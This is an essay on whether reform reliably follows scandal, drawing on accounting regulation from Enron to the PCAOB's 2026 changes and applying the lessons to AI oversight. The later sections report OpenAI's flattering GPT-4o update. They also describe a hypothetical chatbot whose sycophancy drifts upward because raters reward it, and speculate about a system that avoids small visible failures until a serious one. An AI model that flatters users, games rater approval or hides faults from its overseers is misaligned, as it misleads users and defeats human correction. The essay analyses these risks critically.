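One law cannot show whether reform generally follows scandal or whether such reform works. *Corporate Scandals and Regulation* (Hail, Tahoun and Wang, 2018) examines both questions across 26 countries from 1800 to 2015. The journal approved the main methods before the results were known, which made it harder to choose an analysis for its striking results.

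The researchers and their assistants searched leading newspapers in each country for corporate conduct that had caused a public outcry, such as false accounts, embezzlement and fraudulent investment schemes. They gathered laws and rules on accounting and investor protection from official collections and earlier research. At least two members of the team classified each event, and local experts checked the lists. They identified 2,244 scandals and 1,081 regulations. Scandals peaked at 82 in 2002, the year of the WorldCom scandal.

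They then tested whether scandals help to predict later regulation. In simplified form, let R be the number of new regulations in a country in one year and S the number of scandals:

R(this year) = a + b·R(last year) + c·S(last year).

If c is positive, countries tend to regulate more after a year with more scandals, even allowing for how much they already regulated. A second equation swaps R and S to test whether regulation predicts later scandals.

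Both predictions held. Regulation tended to follow scandals, which supports the second half of the hopeful model. But scandals also tended to follow regulation, and Hail and colleagues found no evidence that new rules reduced misconduct. Scandals significantly predicted regulation in 14 of the 26 countries, and regulation predicted scandals in 15. Both relationships disappeared after 1970. By then the sample averaged 33 scandals and 15 regulations a year, so it was hard to tell which came first.

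In *Can Regulators Prevent Corporate Scandals*, a shorter account for a general audience, Hail, Tahoun and Wang say the results cast doubt on whether regulation serves the public. Firms may have moved their misconduct to areas the new rules did not cover, or governments may not have enforced the rules. Another possible reading is that the new rules made it easier to recognize misconduct that was already going on.

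The study also counts exposed misconduct, which can rise while actual misconduct falls. Suppose 100 companies are cheating and the press exposes half of them, causing 50 scandals. If a reform cuts the number of cheating companies to 80 but raises the share exposed to three-quarters, the number of scandals rises to 60. Conversely, a captured regulator that helped companies hide their misconduct would make the record look better.

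The results are therefore good evidence that governments often wait for a scandal before they act. They show little about whether the action works, for which the studies that compared inspected with uninspected auditors are better evidence.

### One cycle from 2000 to 2026

In June 2000 the SEC proposed to stop accounting firms from selling many consulting services to companies they audited. The five largest firms increased their lobbying spending from about $6 million in 1999 to about $9 million in 2000. Forty-six members of Congress called or wrote to SEC chairman Arthur Levitt to question the proposal, and some threatened to cut the SEC's funding. According to Moore and colleagues, those members had received millions of dollars in campaign contributions from the five firms.

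The SEC's final rule, in November, let auditors keep designing financial systems and doing internal audits for their clients under certain conditions. It also required companies to disclose what they paid their auditors. Levitt later called backing down the biggest mistake of his time at the SEC.

Palmrose and Saul (2001) criticized the SEC's reform in *The Push for Auditor Independence*. They had served on a panel that examined a large sample of audits and found none that consulting had damaged. In about a quarter of the cases where an auditor had also done consulting, the panel thought the consulting had improved the audit. The SEC admitted that it lacked evidence of harm but replied that "studies cannot always confirm what common sense makes clear". Palmrose and Saul objected that this was no basis for restructuring a profession, and that audit committees knew more than the SEC about what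 their companies needed.

Even without lobbying, the evidence might have led the SEC to compromise. Levitt was also running out of time, because a new president would take office in January. But the accounting profession's own oversight body had set up the panel, and reviewers looking for damaged audits might not notice a bias that auditors themselves could not see. Before Enron collapsed, most of the people best placed to find evidence against the arrangement were part of it.

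The Enron scandal alone did not change the law quickly. The House of Representatives passed a bill in April 2002, but it made little progress in the Senate until WorldCom, another Andersen client, admitted that summer to an enormous accounting fraud. President Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on July 30. It banned the two services the SEC had been unable to ban in 2000, but it left out tax advice and let the PCAOB grant exceptions. Billy Tauzin, who had been one of the accounting firms' most vocal defenders two years earlier, chaired the House committee that investigated Enron.

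In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its work to the SEC. Supporters said the two bodies duplicated each other's work. Opponents feared losing experienced inspectors and the agreements that let the PCAOB inspect auditors abroad. The provision did not survive in the Senate, whose rules limit what a budget bill may contain.

The board has since begun to undo some of its own rules. Cohn (2026), in *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*, reported in June that the board's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, wanted to revamp its inspections and a new standard on how accounting firms control the quality of their work. Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* describes a proposal to rescind parts of the rules adopted in 2024, including a requirement that the largest auditors hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality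 controls. Accounting firms had complained that the new standard was costly and hard to put into practice. An outside evaluation would partly repeat what inspectors already do, but inspectors examine only a selection of audits, and an evaluation of the whole system could catch what they miss.

*PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reports that in August the board planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate within weeks. Coffee's theory predicts this kind of loss, because investors are the group least able to defend their place. Investors kept some ways to reach the board. In October, *PCAOB Seeks Nominations for Two Advisory Groups* (Bramwell, 2026) reported that the board was seeking new members for its Investor Advisory Group. The board had also just invited public comments on its agenda for the first time, according to *PCAOB updates agenda after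 comment period* (Hagy, 2026). Anyone may comment, but accounting firms have more staff and more reason to do so than scattered investors.

Other changes point toward stricter oversight. In November the board created five specialist enforcement units, covering strategic risk, "super intelligence", global networks of firms, firms outside those networks, and international matters. Each will have its own chief and a staff that includes lawyers and accountants (Bramwell, 2026, *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*). The units are meant to strengthen investigations of misconduct (Prickett, 2026, *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*).

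It is too early to say whether the board is weakening or only reorganizing. New units do not guarantee new cases, and dropping a rule does no harm if the rule was useless. The number of audits the board inspects, the faults it finds and the penalties it imposes over the next few years will be better evidence. The main reform has lasted more than two decades, so a reform can long outlast the attention paid to a scandal. The 2002 law probably helped by creating an organization with its own staff and a guaranteed income from fees on companies and brokers.

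### What the hopeful model needs

The accounting cycle suggests five conditions for repair by scandal:

1. **Someone notices the failure.** Enron's bankruptcy was impossible to miss, but moderate capture may never produce anything so obvious.
2. **Investigators trace it to the feedback.** If they blame only a dishonest individual, the next person in the job will face the same pressures. Moore and colleagues make this criticism of Sarbanes-Oxley, which punishes executives for false accounts but leaves auditors dependent on their clients.
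3. **Enough survives to repair.** The American stock market survived Enron, although many employees lost their savings and Andersen itself did not survive.
4. **People outside the captured loop judge what went wrong.** An auditor's colleagues may find its excuses reasonable because they make the same ones.
5. **The repair outlasts public attention.**

People can notice a failure without acting on it. According to a review in Prospect of work by the political scientists Pepper Culpepper and Taeku Lee, polarization, disinformation and fragmented media can stop a scandal from leading to reform. The review gives the example of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose collapse in 2022 could have prompted new regulation in the United States. People who have already made up their minds about an industry may treat its latest failure as proof that they were right.

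### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI's withdrawal of a version of GPT-4o that flattered users is the best-known case of reform after scandal in AI. The company released the update on Friday, April 25, 2025, and over the weekend users posted examples of the model praising absurd business ideas and endorsing bad decisions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. This response took days, whereas the Sarbanes-Oxley Act became law almost eight months after Enron filed for bankruptcy.

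The episode meets the first and third conditions well. Users noticed the change because it was sudden and crude, and they remembered how the model had behaved a week earlier. The company still had the old version and could restore it, whereas nobody could restore what Enron's employees had lost. Some users may still have acted on bad advice in the meantime.

The second condition also seems to hold. A week after the release, OpenAI said several changes, including the new signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, had together weakened the main reward that kept flattery in check. It also admitted that none of its pre-launch checks had tested for flattery. It promised to add such tests, to let some users try new versions early, and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch even when other measures looked good.

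The fourth condition holds only in part. Outsiders reported the problem, but OpenAI diagnosed the cause, designed the repair and decided when it was finished. Its explanation is plausible, and more credible because it is unflattering to the company. But nobody outside OpenAI had the training records needed to check it, and no regulator followed up as Congress did after Enron.

On the fifth point, the repair removed an extreme case of flattery but left the general tendency in place. Later that year, Cheng and colleagues found that leading models still endorsed users' actions more often than people did. This milder flattery caused no comparable outcry.

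### A slow failure that pleases its raters

Suppose a chatbot supports 40% of the unwise plans its users describe. Each monthly update raises the figure by one percentage point, because users give slightly better ratings to versions that agree with them. After 30 updates, the chatbot supports 70% of unwise plans. If it had changed that much in one weekend, users would probably have complained, as they did about GPT-4o. But each update is too small to notice, and few people remember how the chatbot answered two years earlier.

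The harm would also be hard to trace. Someone who leaves a good job on the chatbot's advice and regrets it can blame the economy, a new employer or their own judgement. Comparing thousands of users might reveal a pattern, but no individual could see it. In Moore and colleagues' terms, most of the losses are missed opportunities spread over people who do not know each other, and such losses seldom cause a backlash.

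Raters are the wrong people to judge this failure because they like it. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model, and so many users objected that it brought the old one back for paying subscribers within days. This shows that public complaints can push a company to keep a model people are attached to, whether or not the model gives them good advice. It does not show that users wanted flattery, since they had various reasons for objecting, including familiarity with the old model and a preference for its style.

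This failure would be survivable for a long time, so nothing would force anyone to repair it. Survivability is an advantage in the hopeful model, but here it would delay the repair. The developer could still discover the drift by giving the first and latest versions of the system the same unwise plans and having experts compare the answers. That would take a few days, but someone would have to decide to do it without waiting for a scandal.

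### Relying on warning failures as AI grows more capable

Some people who accept all this still expect smaller failures to warn us before larger ones, and they have several good arguments. Companies release AI systems in stages, so a fault may appear while a system has limited abilities and people can still undo what it did. Millions of users try things that no test designer would think of. Developers can save the exact model that failed and run it again, whereas Andersen's staff shredded documents that investigators needed.

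Attempts at reform before a scandal also have a poor record. Levitt had legal authority, years of preparation and a proposal much like the one Congress later passed, but he could not get it adopted before a scandal. If governments act mainly after failures, early and limited failures may be the best chance of getting safeguards in place.

However, a developer who fixes only the faults people notice will leave the rest in place. Suppose a system has 100 faults, and users would notice half of them. If the developer fixes 40 of the noticeable faults and none of the others, complaints fall by about 80% but faults fall by only 40%, and most of the remaining faults are ones nobody reports. If further training rewards whatever users don't complain about, new hidden faults may replace the ones the developer fixed, as happened with Williams and colleagues' booking chatbot.

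Greater capability could make this worse. A more capable system can make mistakes that are harder to spot, though experiments on this have so far given mixed results. People are also likely to trust it with decisions that are harder to reverse. A system that planned its behaviour might avoid small failures while people could still correct it, so its first visible failure might be serious. Nobody has shown that ordinary training produces such a system, but a long record of good behaviour would not rule one out.

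Reform after a scandal may also be too slow for AI. After Enron, it took several years to pass a law and complete the first round of inspections. An AI company may release many new versions in that time, so a reform designed for one kind of system may take effect after people have moved to another. Companies can act much faster than governments, as OpenAI did, but then they are judging their own work.

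Warning failures are therefore most useful for faults that are sudden, obvious and unpleasant for users, and least useful for faults that develop slowly and please raters. The slow, pleasing faults are the ones most likely to accompany capture, and continuing improvement on the other kind is little evidence of improvement on them.

Even a useful warning leaves little time to work out a response. In 2002 Congress relied on proposals written years earlier, and Romano complains that nobody had properly checked them against the evidence. Developers and governments could test possible reforms to AI oversight now, as Duflo and colleagues did for pollution audits, so that some proposals that work are ready when the next failure comes.
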